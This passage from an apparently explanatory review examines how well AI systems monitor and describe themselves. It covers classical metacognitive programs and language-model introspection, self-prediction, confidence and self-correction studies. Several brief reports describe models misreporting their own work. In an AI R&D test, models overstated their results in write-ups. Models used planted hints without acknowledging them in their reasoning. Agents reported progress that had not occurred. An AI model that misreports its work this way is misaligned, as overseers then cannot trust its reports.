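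In a further story, the dog barks at a rug, which is neither alive nor a container, so Meta-AQUA retrieves neither of its explanations. It classifies the right explanation as one it has never learned and prepares to acquire it. While storing the "new" explanation, it finds the old one in memory and detects that it had failed to retrieve it. It then merges the two into the rule that dogs may bark at hiding places. Cox and Ram argue that fixed if-then rules could not make this diagnosis, since a program cannot determine in advance whether it failed to retrieve something or never stored it.

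### What the story tests compared

Cox and Ram ran three versions of Meta-AQUA on 166 stories, divided into six series. One version used learning goals to plan the order of its learning methods. Another went straight from the diagnosis to the methods and applied them in random order. The third did not learn. For each odd or interesting event, a version earned one point for asking a question, another for giving any answer and a third for an answer the researcher judged correct.

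| Version | Average points per series | Average improvement over no learning |
|---|---|---|
| Planned learning | 93.7 | 102.7% |
| Learning in random order | 76.0 | 65.7% |
| No learning | 46.7 | – |

The planning version scored highest in every series, by 4 to 37 points. In one series of 24 stories, it gave 25 correct answers, the random version 7 and the version without learning 1. The random version learned more often than the planning version, 26 times against 8. On one story it scored lower than the version that never learned, so badly ordered learning can do harm.

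Cox and Ram conclude that introspection is necessary for effective learning, but their test doesn't support a claim that strong. Both learning versions diagnosed their failures from the trace, so the experiment never switched off the self-model and instead measured the value of planning what to learn. Cox and Ram left a test without self-diagnosis to future research. Random order is also a weak baseline. A programmer could fix a sensible order in advance, always changing definitions before recall cues, and might get much of the same benefit without learning goals.

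The tests also provide little evidence about unforeseen failures. Meta-AQUA could diagnose only four of the sixteen causes on the list: missing knowledge, incorrect knowledge, and missing or incorrect links for recalling it. Cox and Ram had adapted the story generator and added the police officer and the dog themselves, so the dog's behaviour was new to Meta-AQUA but not to them. They had also not implemented the step that checks whether Meta-AQUA's learning had worked, so a wrong diagnosis could remain until it caused another failure.

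### Describing what each part is for

Ashok Goel and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology built self-models that describe a program much as an engineer describes a machine, specifying what each part is for, how it works and what knowledge it uses. Eleni Stroulia's Autognostic was an early system of this kind. Cox and Ram note that its analysis of how such a "device" could fail produced types of failure similar to those in their own work.

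A self-model that describes what each part of a program is meant to do can expose faults that nobody has listed. For example, a delivery program might have one part that looks up an address and another that plans a route to it. The self-model specifies that the first part must produce an address within the city. If a van sets off for another country, the trace shows that the address was wrong before the route planner received it. The designer didn't have to foresee the typing error or corrupted file that caused the problem, but did have to specify that addresses should be in the city.

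Murdock (2000), in *Model-Based Reflection for Agent Evolution*, used such models to give programs new abilities. The system, REM, started with a program that planned how to take devices apart, and had to turn it into one that put them together. REM used the self-model to find several places where it could reverse the process, such as when adding each action to the plan or when carrying it out. Reversing an action in both places would cancel out, but the model was not detailed enough to show this. REM therefore chose where to make the reversals by trial and error, using the same Q-learning method as the grid-world program.

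The main test was to assemble a roof in which each new board blocked access to the screws behind it, so only one order would work. As the number of boards grew, an ordinary planner and Q-learning alone took several orders of magnitude longer, while REM's time stayed fairly steady. When Murdock changed the design so that the boards no longer obstructed each other, the ordinary planner was faster than REM.

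These comparisons favoured REM in several ways. Each method ran only until it solved a problem once, so Q-learning got no benefit from practice, though Murdock reports that repeated problems led to the same general conclusion. REM also had the disassembly program and its stored plans, which the other methods lacked. Most importantly for unforeseen problems, Murdock had prepared REM for assembly, even though the task was new to the original program. REM already had a procedure for inverting programs, and Murdock specified that assembly was the inverse of disassembly.

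Murdock recognised the risk of having "reduced the problem of providing flexible reasoning to the problem of providing flexible reasoning". The proposed solution is for the self-model to solve part of the problem, which may leave a remainder small enough for general methods such as planning and trial and error. This answers the sceptic better than a longer list of faults would, because general methods can find solutions that no designer wrote down. But it works only if the self-model directs the search to the right place.

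### Narrowing the search in Freeciv

*Using Model-Based Reflection to Guide Reinforcement Learning* (Ulam, Goel and colleagues, 2005) tested this idea in the strategy game Freeciv, where a program had to defend a city. When the program failed, it used a self-model and traces of its decisions to find the faulty part of its reasoning. It then learned from rewards only in the situations relevant to that part.

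Suppose ten yes-or-no facts describe the state of the game. They can combine in 1,024 ways, and a plain learner may have to try actions in all of them. If the self-model traces the failure to a decision that depends on only four of the facts, the learner has 16 combinations to explore.

The program learned to defend the city as well as hand-coded programs did, and it learned faster than the same kind of learner without a self-model. Ulam, Jones and Goel reported the same pattern in 2008 in *Combining Model-Based Meta-Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning For Adapting Game-Playing Agents*, where they compared their program with one that an expert had designed.

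This comparison is fairer than MIDCA's garden test because both programs could learn. It suggests that a self-model can add something to learning, at least for one task in one game. But the self-model also contained knowledge about the task. *Optimizing Strategic Game Planning via Analogy & Regression* (2018) points out that people had built the 2008 model by hand. A plain learner might have learned just as fast if its designer had told it which facts mattered to each decision. And since an expert could write an equally good defender, city defence was hardly beyond what a designer could foresee.

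The group also found a kind of failure that it could not diagnose with its models of purpose. *Retrospective Self-Adaptation of an Agent's Domain Knowledge* (Jones and Goel, 2008) considers a Freeciv program that chooses where to build cities. A model of the program's reasoning may show that the choice of site was at fault, but not which belief behind that choice was wrong.

Jones and Goel's solution was to arrange the beliefs in a hierarchy and attach a check against the game to each one. For example, the estimate of a site's value might depend on a prediction of population growth, which depends on the food available nearby. If the city produces less than predicted, the program checks the estimates from the top down, following the errors until it reaches a wrong estimate whose inputs were all correct, and corrects that one. They sketched a proof that, under certain assumptions, starting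 at the top is the most informative order for the checks.

Checking beliefs against the game protects the program from relying on a mistaken self-model, but it doesn't give the program new concepts. The method changes how the program calculates each estimate, but not the structure of the hierarchy. If cities fail because of hostile neighbours and the hierarchy doesn't represent neighbours, the program can only adjust its estimates of other things. Jones and Goel had also not yet connected the method to REM.

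In later work, people supplied more of what was new. In *Adapting Game-Playing Agents to Game Requirements*, Jones, Parnin and colleagues had a game designer specify the requirements of a new version of the game, and the old programs would then adapt to it. *Interactive Meta-Reasoning* proposes an environment in which a designer and a program redesign the program together. This is a sensible use of self-models, but it still relies on human foresight.

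### Are the kinds of failure finite?

The metacognitive-loop group answers the sceptic most directly. In *Ontologies for Reasoning about Failures in AI Systems*, Schmill, Josyula and colleagues accept that nobody can list every situation a system will meet. But they propose that there are only finitely many kinds of failure, if failures are described abstractly enough. Designers could then list every kind without foreseeing every particular failure.

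They built three linked ontologies, or hierarchies of concepts, for the three steps of the loop. One covers signs of trouble, another covers types of failure and the third covers responses. A violated expectation activates general concepts in the first hierarchy. Links from these lead to possible failures and then to general responses, which become more specific until they reach something the host system can do. If a response fails, the loop lowers its confidence in the diagnosis behind it and tries the next. The group's tank player and its train dialogue program, Alfred, pass through the same general concepts:

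| Step | Tank game | Train dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Violated expectation | The tank will survive | The record of the user's wishes will be consistent |
| General sign | Unanticipated change of state | Unanticipated change of state |
| General failure | Error in a model or procedure | Error in a model or procedure |
| Specific repair | Learn about armed pillboxes and plan to fire at them | Drop the old request, then reconsider which train the user meant |

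Only the middle two rows carry over from one system to the other. The host's designer still has to specify the repairs the host can carry out, and must also supply the expectations unless the loop learns them. The group wrote the general concepts and the links between them, and expected to revise both after working through many more examples. It had already used earlier versions of the loop on both problems. The examples therefore show that one set of concepts can describe two known failures, but not that it would fit a third system whose failures the group had never seen. Schmill and colleagues give no figures comparing either program with and without the ontologies.

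The claim that failures are finite is true if the categories are broad enough, but such categories don't help much. The single category "something is wrong" would cover every failure without diagnosing any. More specific categories give better guidance but leave more gaps. "Error in a model" covers both a lost tank and a misunderstood request, but the system can't work out from it what to change. In the tank game, the system found that out by trial and error. For failures that nobody foresaw, the most useful part of the ontology may be its link to a general response such as "activate learning", which a simple alarm could also trigger.

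Cox and Perlis describe a later version that calculates how probable each type of failure is from the signs the loop has observed. This helps it choose between the failures on its list, but it can't assign a probability to a failure that isn't listed. It may instead assign a high probability to a listed failure with similar signs, and could then be confident in the wrong diagnosis. Cox and Perlis write that the loop has been effective in numerous domains, but the work they cite includes the grid-world and dialogue programs, whose developers chose the problems.

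### Who monitors the monitor?

A monitor can also fail, and it may then be unable to detect its own failure. If a fault stops it from running, it raises no alarm, just as when nothing is wrong. A second monitor could watch the first, but it could also fail undetected. In the early 2000s, Catriona Kennedy and Aaron Sloman explored an alternative in which software agents monitor each other, including each other's monitoring, so that if one agent's monitor stops, another agent can detect it.

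Mutual monitoring removes the need for a top level that nothing observes, but the agents can still fail together. Two copies of the same monitor will miss the same faults, and a single event, such as a power failure, may disable both. Different designs make this less likely, but the designers may still have overlooked the same problem. If two agents each report that the other is faulty, the system needs other evidence to decide which is right.

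### Letting outsiders choose the faults

None of these tests separates faults the program didn't know about from faults its designers didn't foresee. A test that did would need someone other than the developers to choose the faults after development had finished, as the experimenters did for the smart-home agent. Security specialists do something similar when they hire a "red team" to attack a system in ways its builders have not seen.

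A decisive test would compare two versions of a system with the same learning methods and computing budget. One would have a self-model and the other only an alarm for poor results. Afterwards, judges who had not seen the scores would sort the faults according to whether the self-model had terms to describe them. These invented results show one possible outcome:

| Version | Recovery from faults the self-model can describe | Recovery from faults it cannot describe |
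|---|---|---|
| Self-model | 80% | 50% |
| Alarm only | 50% | 50% |

This pattern would support the sceptic's view that the self-model helps only with failures its designers prepared it for. A clear advantage for the self-model in the last column would count against that view. If the self-model did worse there than the alarm, it would probably be because it was misclassifying unfamiliar faults as familiar ones.

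The number of faults in each column matters as much as the recovery rates. If the self-model could describe 45 of 50 faults chosen by outsiders, it would recover from 77% of all 50, against 50% for the alarm. The defenders would then be right that a short list can cover most of what goes wrong, even though the self-model did not help with faults outside that list. If it could describe only 5 of the 50, its overall recovery rate would be 53%, and few designers would think the extra 3 points worth building it for.

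## How accurately do language models describe themselves?

Meta-AQUA diagnosed its failures from an accurate record of its own decisions, though its diagnoses could be wrong. A language model keeps no such record. It converts text into lists of numbers called activations, passes them through many layers, and produces a probability for each possible next word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, points out that a rule-based system can display the rule it has just executed, whereas a language model's computation is highly nonlinear.

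When a language model explains how it reached an answer, it generates the explanation the same way it generates any other text. Its training data include many passages in which people describe their own thinking, so it can write a convincing account whether or not the account matches its computation. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning is also generated text and may leave out what influenced the answer. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models used hints that researchers had planted in a question but acknowledged using them in only a minority of cases.

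A model can describe its abilities, its confidence or its internal states. If it recommends an antibiotic, it might report that it usually answers such questions correctly, that this answer is uncertain, or that one symptom determined its choice. It could be accurate about one of these and inaccurate about the others. For instance, it could learn its average score on medical questions from a published test, without any access to its own activations.

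### Predicting its own behaviour

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could predict their own answers. The researchers might ask a model to imagine completing the phrase "Near the summits of Mount" and to give the second letter of its response. If the model would write "Fuji", the correct prediction is "u". They checked the prediction by giving the model the phrase in a separate conversation.

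Another model might also guess "Fuji", so a correct prediction alone doesn't prove self-knowledge. The researchers therefore fine-tuned (further trained) Llama 70B on examples of its own behaviour, and GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. Both models then predicted what Llama would do on new tasks. The researchers repeated the comparison with GPT-4o as the model being predicted.

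| Model whose behaviour they predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

GPT-4o and Llama each predicted their own behaviour better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More training examples would probably not have closed the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%. The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behaviour with training that contained no questions about the model. Afterwards, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%.

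Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates its answer internally and then works out the property it was asked about. This would be more like running a program again than reading its log. It would also explain why models could not predict the main character of a story they would write, since they would have to simulate a long response first. Models also had no advantage in predicting themselves on a more practically important question, whether they would change their answer under pressure such as "Are you sure?". Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

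Later results are mixed. Song and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, compared models' judgements about sentences, such as whether they were grammatical, with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched another model's. By contrast, *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) concludes from a new set of tests that leading models have special access to their own behaviour without being specifically trained for it. But success did not carry over easily from one task or model to another.

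Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, also tested models without fine-tuning them. In the Second Chance Game, Ackerman told a model that its earlier answer to a question was wrong and asked it to choose a different one. The model couldn't see the earlier answer, so it had to work out what it would have said. In the control, Ackerman told the model that its answer had been lost and asked it to choose again. Three OpenAI models changed their answers more often in the game than in the control on both sets of multiple-choice questions. Guessing, choosing implausible answers or adding randomness could not explain the pattern. But even the best models changed their answers only about half as much as they should have.

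### Forecasting success

A system that decides whether to attempt a task needs to know how likely it is to succeed. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of completing each of 1,140 short programming tasks, then had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most gave somewhat higher estimates for the tasks they completed than for those they failed.

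A second experiment tested whether the models could use their estimates to make good decisions. Each model was offered nine jobs, one at a time, and could accept or decline each one. If it accepted, it earned $1 for succeeding and lost $1 for failing. On average, half of the jobs were within its ability. To make the most money, it should accept a job only when its chance of success is above 50%.

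A model can rank jobs perfectly by its chance of success and still accept jobs it can't do. Suppose each success earns $1, each failure loses $1, and the model can do five of ten jobs. If it estimates a 95% chance of success on those five and 85% on the rest, it will accept all ten and earn nothing. If it lowered every estimate by 40 percentage points, it would accept only the five it can do and earn $5.

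The models differed in how well they learned from earlier jobs. Claude Sonnet 3.5 came to accept only about half the offers and its profits rose, although it became no better at telling which jobs it could do. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made almost no profit. All the models kept predicting success rates above 50%, even though they had failed half the time in the history they could see. Predictions from a running tally of successes, the simplest kind of classical performance model, would have averaged 50%.

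Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 499 tasks that required many steps and asked for a new forecast after each step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so, although the researchers had expected forecasts to improve as models gained information. Models that write out extended reasoning did no better than the others. On the short tasks, more capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend. The newest models in these experiments were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer ones may forecast better.

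*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) also found that models were too confident overall. Their confidence fell during a task, but by similar amounts whether they went on to succeed or fail, so the drop gave little warning of failure.

Models can also describe their finished work inaccurately. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The models had not seen the human method, and their experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but both models overstated their results in their write-ups. This might be a failure of self-knowledge, or the models might have imitated the confident tone of published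 research.

### Confidence in a particular answer

A model could predict its success fairly well without using any internal signal of certainty. For example, it might have learned from its training data that people find long or obscure questions hard. Ackerman's Delegate Game was designed to distinguish the use of an internal signal from reliance on such cues. For each question, a model can either answer or pass it to a teammate whose past performance it has seen. The team earns points for correct answers, so the model should give the teammate the questions it would probably get wrong itself. The model never has to describe its confidence, which avoids plausible but invented reports.

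Ackerman had already asked each model the same questions and recorded its answers. The analysis measured how closely the model's decisions matched whether it had answered correctly, after controlling for signs of difficulty such as topic, length and human ratings. For some models, it also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. The result is a partial correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

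Many models scored above 0, but the highest score across 17 models and four sets of questions was only 0.3. This measure may underestimate their self-knowledge, because a model can accurately report that it is certain and still answer incorrectly. When Ackerman measured certainty by how the model spread its probabilities over the possible answers, the best score was almost 0.5. Newer models generally did better on both measures.

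Even so, most models used their sense of certainty badly. Several delegated questions with numerical answers more often than others, although they had done better than average on those. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 delegated well enough for the team to beat both the model and the teammate working alone. It did so on two of the four sets, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes explained its decisions without prompting, but the explanations often contradicted each other.

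### Detecting an inserted concept

Researchers can check a report about internal states more directly if they change the states themselves. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this by inserting concepts into the activations of Claude models:

1. *Find the concept.* Record the model's activations when someone asks it to talk about bread, then subtract its average activations for other words. What remains is a pattern that represents bread.
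2. *Ask.* Tell the model that a researcher may inject "thoughts" into its activations, and ask whether it detects one.
3. *Insert.* Add the pattern while the model processes the question and writes its answer.

In simplified form, the last step is

New activations = original activations + strength × concept pattern

An answer counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought, named it correctly, and reported it before writing the word itself. Without the last condition, a model could pass by writing "bread" because of the inserted pattern and then inferring from the out-of-place word that something had happened.

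Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best settings. The standard Claude models reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials when nothing was injected. Inserting a concept also did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so the insertion was not simply pushing it towards that word. But the model had been told what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the concept. The experiment also could not verify the models' descriptions of how the injected thoughts "felt".

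Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to the way classical systems compare expectations with results. Lindsey put an irrelevant word, such as "bread", into one of Opus 4.1's replies and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model called it an accident. But when Lindsey also inserted the pattern for bread into the model's activations from before the reply, it said the word was intended. The model therefore seems to have checked the reply against its earlier activations, and altering those activations can make this check give the wrong answer.

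### Detection without diagnosis

Two teams repeated the main test on models that outside researchers can inspect internally. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested two very large models with 821 concepts. Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, studied several models, including Gemma 3 27B. The table gives the best rates for Lederman and Mahowald's models, and Qwen's best rates come from different layers. The studies used different settings, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

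| Model | Detected an injected concept | Detected and named it | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | At least about 20% | About 20% | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B with its tendency to refuse removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

The open models often detected that something was wrong but failed to identify it. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 74.8% of the time. Incorrect guesses tended to be common, concrete words with no clear connection to the inserted concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect an anomaly and then guess its content.

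Qwen raised no false alarms, but it had only 30 trials without an injection, so its true false-alarm rate could be nearly 10%. Inserted concepts also caused other kinds of false reports. At one of the settings that worked well, Qwen reported feeling as though it had hands in 29% of trials, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than either of these, so a general tendency to say "yes" can explain only part of the result.

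Macar and colleagues found internal evidence that detection is more than such a tendency. In Gemma, some components respond to many kinds of unusual activation and suppress other components that would produce the answer "no". The components that identify the concept are mostly separate and sit in later layers. The ability also depends on training. Before Gemma was trained as an assistant, it reported an injected thought about 40% of the time, whether or not one had been injected. In another model, OLMo, accurate detection first appeared after training on pairs of better and worse responses.

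In the metacognitive loop's terms, these models can sometimes note an anomaly but are much worse at assessing it. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that even the detection may be less specific than it seems, because a simple rule could trigger a report of tampering whenever the activations became unusually large, without representing anything about the model's thoughts.

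In one experiment, researchers added a condition in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and would relate everything to it, but they did not change the model's activations directly. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported an injected thought in this condition too. When the researchers asked the models whether the text, the activations or neither had been altered, Llama did little better than chance and Qwen usually chose "no change".

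Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be detecting irregularity in general. This is a serious objection to claims that models can detect when someone has altered their activations. But a strange prompt also changes a model's activations, so a model that confuses the prompt with deliberate alteration may still have access to its internal state and be unable to identify the cause of the change. The researchers also could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used, which might have done better.

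### Special access or good inference?

Privileged access is a way of knowing about oneself that is not available to an observer. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger. People usually know they are hungry without observing their own behaviour, but others have to infer it from outward signs. Researchers disagree about whether a model needs privileged access to count as introspective.

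Researchers disagree about whether a model introspects when it works out its temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, from text it has just written. Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, count this as introspection under a less demanding definition. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) argues that this isn't enough, because another model could read the same text and draw the same conclusion. In its experiments, models judged their own temperature no better than chance and no better than other models did.

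Both sides could be right about different uses. If an operator only wants to know whether the temperature is too high, an accurate inference from the text is as useful as privileged access. But inference would help much less with a fault that leaves no signs in the text, such as a model's reliance on a hint it never mentions.

Some tests that seemed to demonstrate privileged access can be solved without it. In one, researchers sorted descriptions of everyday actions into two groups according to a pattern in a model's activations, then showed the model some labeled examples and asked it to sort new ones. The model did well, which suggested that it could read the pattern. But Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on only a basic representation of the words, and these did as well as the model or better. When the groups came from a pattern unrelated to the meaning of the descriptions,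 the model did little better than always choosing the more common group.

The control needed to distinguish privileged access from inference depends on the claim being tested. For predictions of behaviour, the usual control is a second model with the same information, as in Binder and colleagues' experiments. For models trained to report on their activations, *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) proposes training a different model to give the same reports as a control. But Song and colleagues warn that two models may differ in their training data or in what they learn easily, so one may predict itself better for reasons unrelated to introspection. A fairer comparison would use a second model as similar as possible to the first.

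The most direct control for reports about internal states is to change the activations while keeping the text the same. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) does this by altering the activations at one of several positions in a text, or at none, and asking the model which position changed. The text contains no clue, and a tendency to answer "yes" would not help the model find the right position. Like the proposed test of giving MIDCA a trace from the wrong trial, this method tests whether a report depends on the internal record it is supposed to describe.

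Passing such a test shows that a model has access to the state the researchers changed, but it may lack access to other states. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is not universal or reliable. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) adds that accurate reports are often not enough to establish introspection, and that researchers also need evidence of the mechanism that produces the reports.

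Most of these tests cover a simple behaviour or an artificial change, whereas MIDCA's trace helped it find the cause of a bad decision. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment closer to MIDCA's case, in which Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to make choices by giving particular weights to different features. The models could then report those weights accurately, but they might have been recalling a stored description of themselves instead of observing each decision. Researchers could test this by altering the activations that carry one of the weights during a single decision, then asking the model how it decided. A model recalling a stored description would still report the old weight.

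## Does self-knowledge make language models more reliable?

A model that correctly reports how it makes its choices can still make bad ones. Self-knowledge improves reliability only if the system uses it to avoid or repair mistakes. The classical record supports four predictions about when that will happen:

| Prediction | Classical example | Who has most reason to expect it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring helps after a large change and can do harm when nothing is wrong | Grid-world monitors that discarded what the program had learned | Advocates of a general loop, whose own formula weighs repairs against false alarms |
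| A diagnosis helps only if a suitable repair exists | Remote Agent's second set of thrusters | Supporters of Soar, who rely on ordinary problem solving to find the repair |
| Outside feedback helps more than unaided self-inspection | EURISKO's corrupted ratings | Roboticists who check self-models against the world |
| Gains shrink against a rival with equal learning and computing | The tutor with broken links | Sceptics |

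Few people on any side would reject these outright. The sides disagree about how much advantage would remain after a fair comparison. Advocates of the loop expect some, while firm sceptics expect almost none.

The analogy with classical systems is weak in two ways. First, engineers wrote Livingstone's self-model, but a language model learns about itself in training. It may therefore recognise faults that no designer listed, but there is no list of the faults it covers for designers to consult. Second, the same network usually produces both the answer and the check, so a gap in its knowledge can cause a mistake and also keep the check from catching it.

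Language models also contain far more knowledge than any classical system. Lenat and Feigenbaum proposed broad knowledge as a remedy for brittleness, and it should make suitable repairs easier to find. But it also makes a model without self-monitoring a much stronger baseline.

### When a second look helps

In self-correction, a model reviews its own answer and may replace it. Let p be the share of answers that are right at first, f the share of wrong answers that the review fixes, and s the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy rises only when

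(1 − p) × f > p × s

This is the Maryland group's condition for useful monitoring, assuming every answer counts equally. It gets harder to meet as a model improves. A model that is right half the time becomes more accurate if it corrects wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoils right ones. A model that is right 90% of the time has to correct wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which it spoils right ones.

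Early models became less accurate when they reviewed their own answers. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports tests in which models reviewed their answers twice without being told whether they were right. GPT-4's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 89.0%, and GPT-3.5's on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 41.8%. When the researchers used the correct answers to stop the review of anything already right, the scores instead rose to 97.5% and 89.7%. This prevented the models from changing right answers to wrong ones, and on multiple-choice questions, each request for another attempt also hinted that the last choice was wrong.

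*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) reported better results with neutral prompts and a temperature of zero. These settings can't be the whole explanation, because Huang and colleagues had also tested GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 at zero temperature, with a prompt that allowed for the answer being right or wrong, and accuracy still fell.

Newer models do better, but unevenly. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models review their own answers without outside help. The last two columns of the table convert some of their results into shares of the answers that were initially wrong or initially right.

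| Model and task | Accuracy before and after | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logical formulas | 75.6% → 93.6% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, mixed reasoning | 35.0% → 34.5% | 20% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, mixed reasoning | 84.0% → 85.1% | 25% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, expert questions | 34.2% → 35.4% | 16% | 27% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, expert questions | 13.5% → 20.0% | 17% | 63% |

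The logic task asks for values that make a formula true. These are hard to find but easy to check, because the model can put them back into the formula. This test doesn't depend on the model's opinion of its answer. DeepSeek's gain on expert questions is much weaker evidence of self-knowledge. It changed most of its right answers to wrong ones, and its score still rose because it had so few right answers to begin with.

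*MatSciBench* (2025), a study of materials science questions, fits the inequality well. Across five models that do not write out extended reasoning, self-correction made 342 right answers wrong and corrected 233 wrong ones. Accuracy fell most on easy questions, by 2.6%, against 1.1% on hard ones. In about 70% of the spoiled answers, the model had found an error that wasn't there. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that corrects more answers than it spoils. The model divides its reasoning into separate steps, looks for the faulty one and starts again from there. But with each round, the model became worse at recognising the right answers still under review.

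Reasoning models already review their work before they answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined what eight such models wrote after first reaching a possible answer to a maths problem. Over 90% of these reflections confirmed the earlier answer, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. The reflections made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, though they should do the opposite if the purpose is to catch errors.

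All these experiments measured accuracy on ordinary questions. None of them shows how well a model recovers when something changes.

### After a tool breaks

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is the closest counterpart to the grid-world tests. It gave models tasks that required a chain of software tools, such as looking up a share price and converting it into euros, and then made a tool fail. The tool returned either an error message or a plausible but wrong result, and the failure either affected a single call or was permanent. Each model attempted the tasks with a standard prompt and with one that made it aware of possible failures.

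| Model | Success with no failure, standard → aware | Success after a failure, standard → aware |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% → 76.3% | 21.9% → 42.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 71.3% → 68.8% | 26.4% → 46.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.0% → 71.5% | 31.2% → 43.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 69.8% → 68.0% | 31.1% → 40.8% |

This supports the prediction that monitoring helps after a change. When no tools failed, six of the nine models did slightly worse with the new prompt and three did slightly better. The average loss was about half a point, which could be due to chance. If these figures are accurate, the prompt would benefit Claude when tools fail in more than about 4% of tasks, and Gemini when they fail in more than about 11%.

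But the prompt only led the models to expect that things might go wrong, which is not a self-model, and the people who wrote it had also chosen the failures. Even with the prompt, Claude succeeded in only 27.8% of tasks in which a tool returned a plausible but wrong result once. Zhu and colleagues found that models trusted such results too readily, and they estimate that tolerance of failures improves 3.66 times more slowly with model size than ordinary task performance does. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) found that robustness dropped sharply even in agents with high success on undisturbed tasks, so accuracy tests are a poor substitute for tests of recovery.

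An agent also has to detect a change before it can respond. In *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), eight models controlled an agent in simulated rooms. The experimenters made some actions fail and undid some finished steps, without sending an error message. The models often reported progress when nothing had changed, and they failed to detect that finished steps had been undone. Their stated confidence still helped somewhat to tell correct judgements from incorrect ones, so a supervisor could use it to choose which reports to check. The experiment measured whether the models detected changes, which is necessary for recovery but does not guarantee it.

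### Feedback from outside

In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested the self-correction method Reflexion with and without outside tools such as search. Averaged over several models, accuracy on school maths problems was 86.5% with no correction, 67.6% with unaided Reflexion and 89.9% with Reflexion and tools. Other unaided methods did much better than unaided Reflexion. Self-Refine, for example, beat the baseline on all six tests where the researchers report its results. Its largest gain, 22 points, was on a set of science questions with a weak baseline of 18.6%, worse than guessing among four options.

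In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied what makes feedback useful. Five models attempted tasks that required specialist knowledge, and a grader checked each answer against a list of requirements. The researchers measured how many of the initially missed requirements a model met in a later attempt.

| What the model received before trying again | Missed requirements repaired |
|---|---|
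| Nothing, not even its earlier answer | 36.5% |
| Its earlier answers and the fact that they had failed | 34.4% |
| A critique from a model without the grading criteria | 36.8% |
| A critique from a model with the grading criteria | 73.8% |

A critique without new information was no better than a fresh start. This may be because, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) states, a second call to a model adds no outside evidence if it uses only the same record. The last row exaggerates what users can expect, though, because they seldom have the marking scheme. In programming, a test can supply outside evidence. A placebo-controlled experiment with small code models, *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), found that the useful part of the feedback was the results of running the program, not the model's criticism of its own code.

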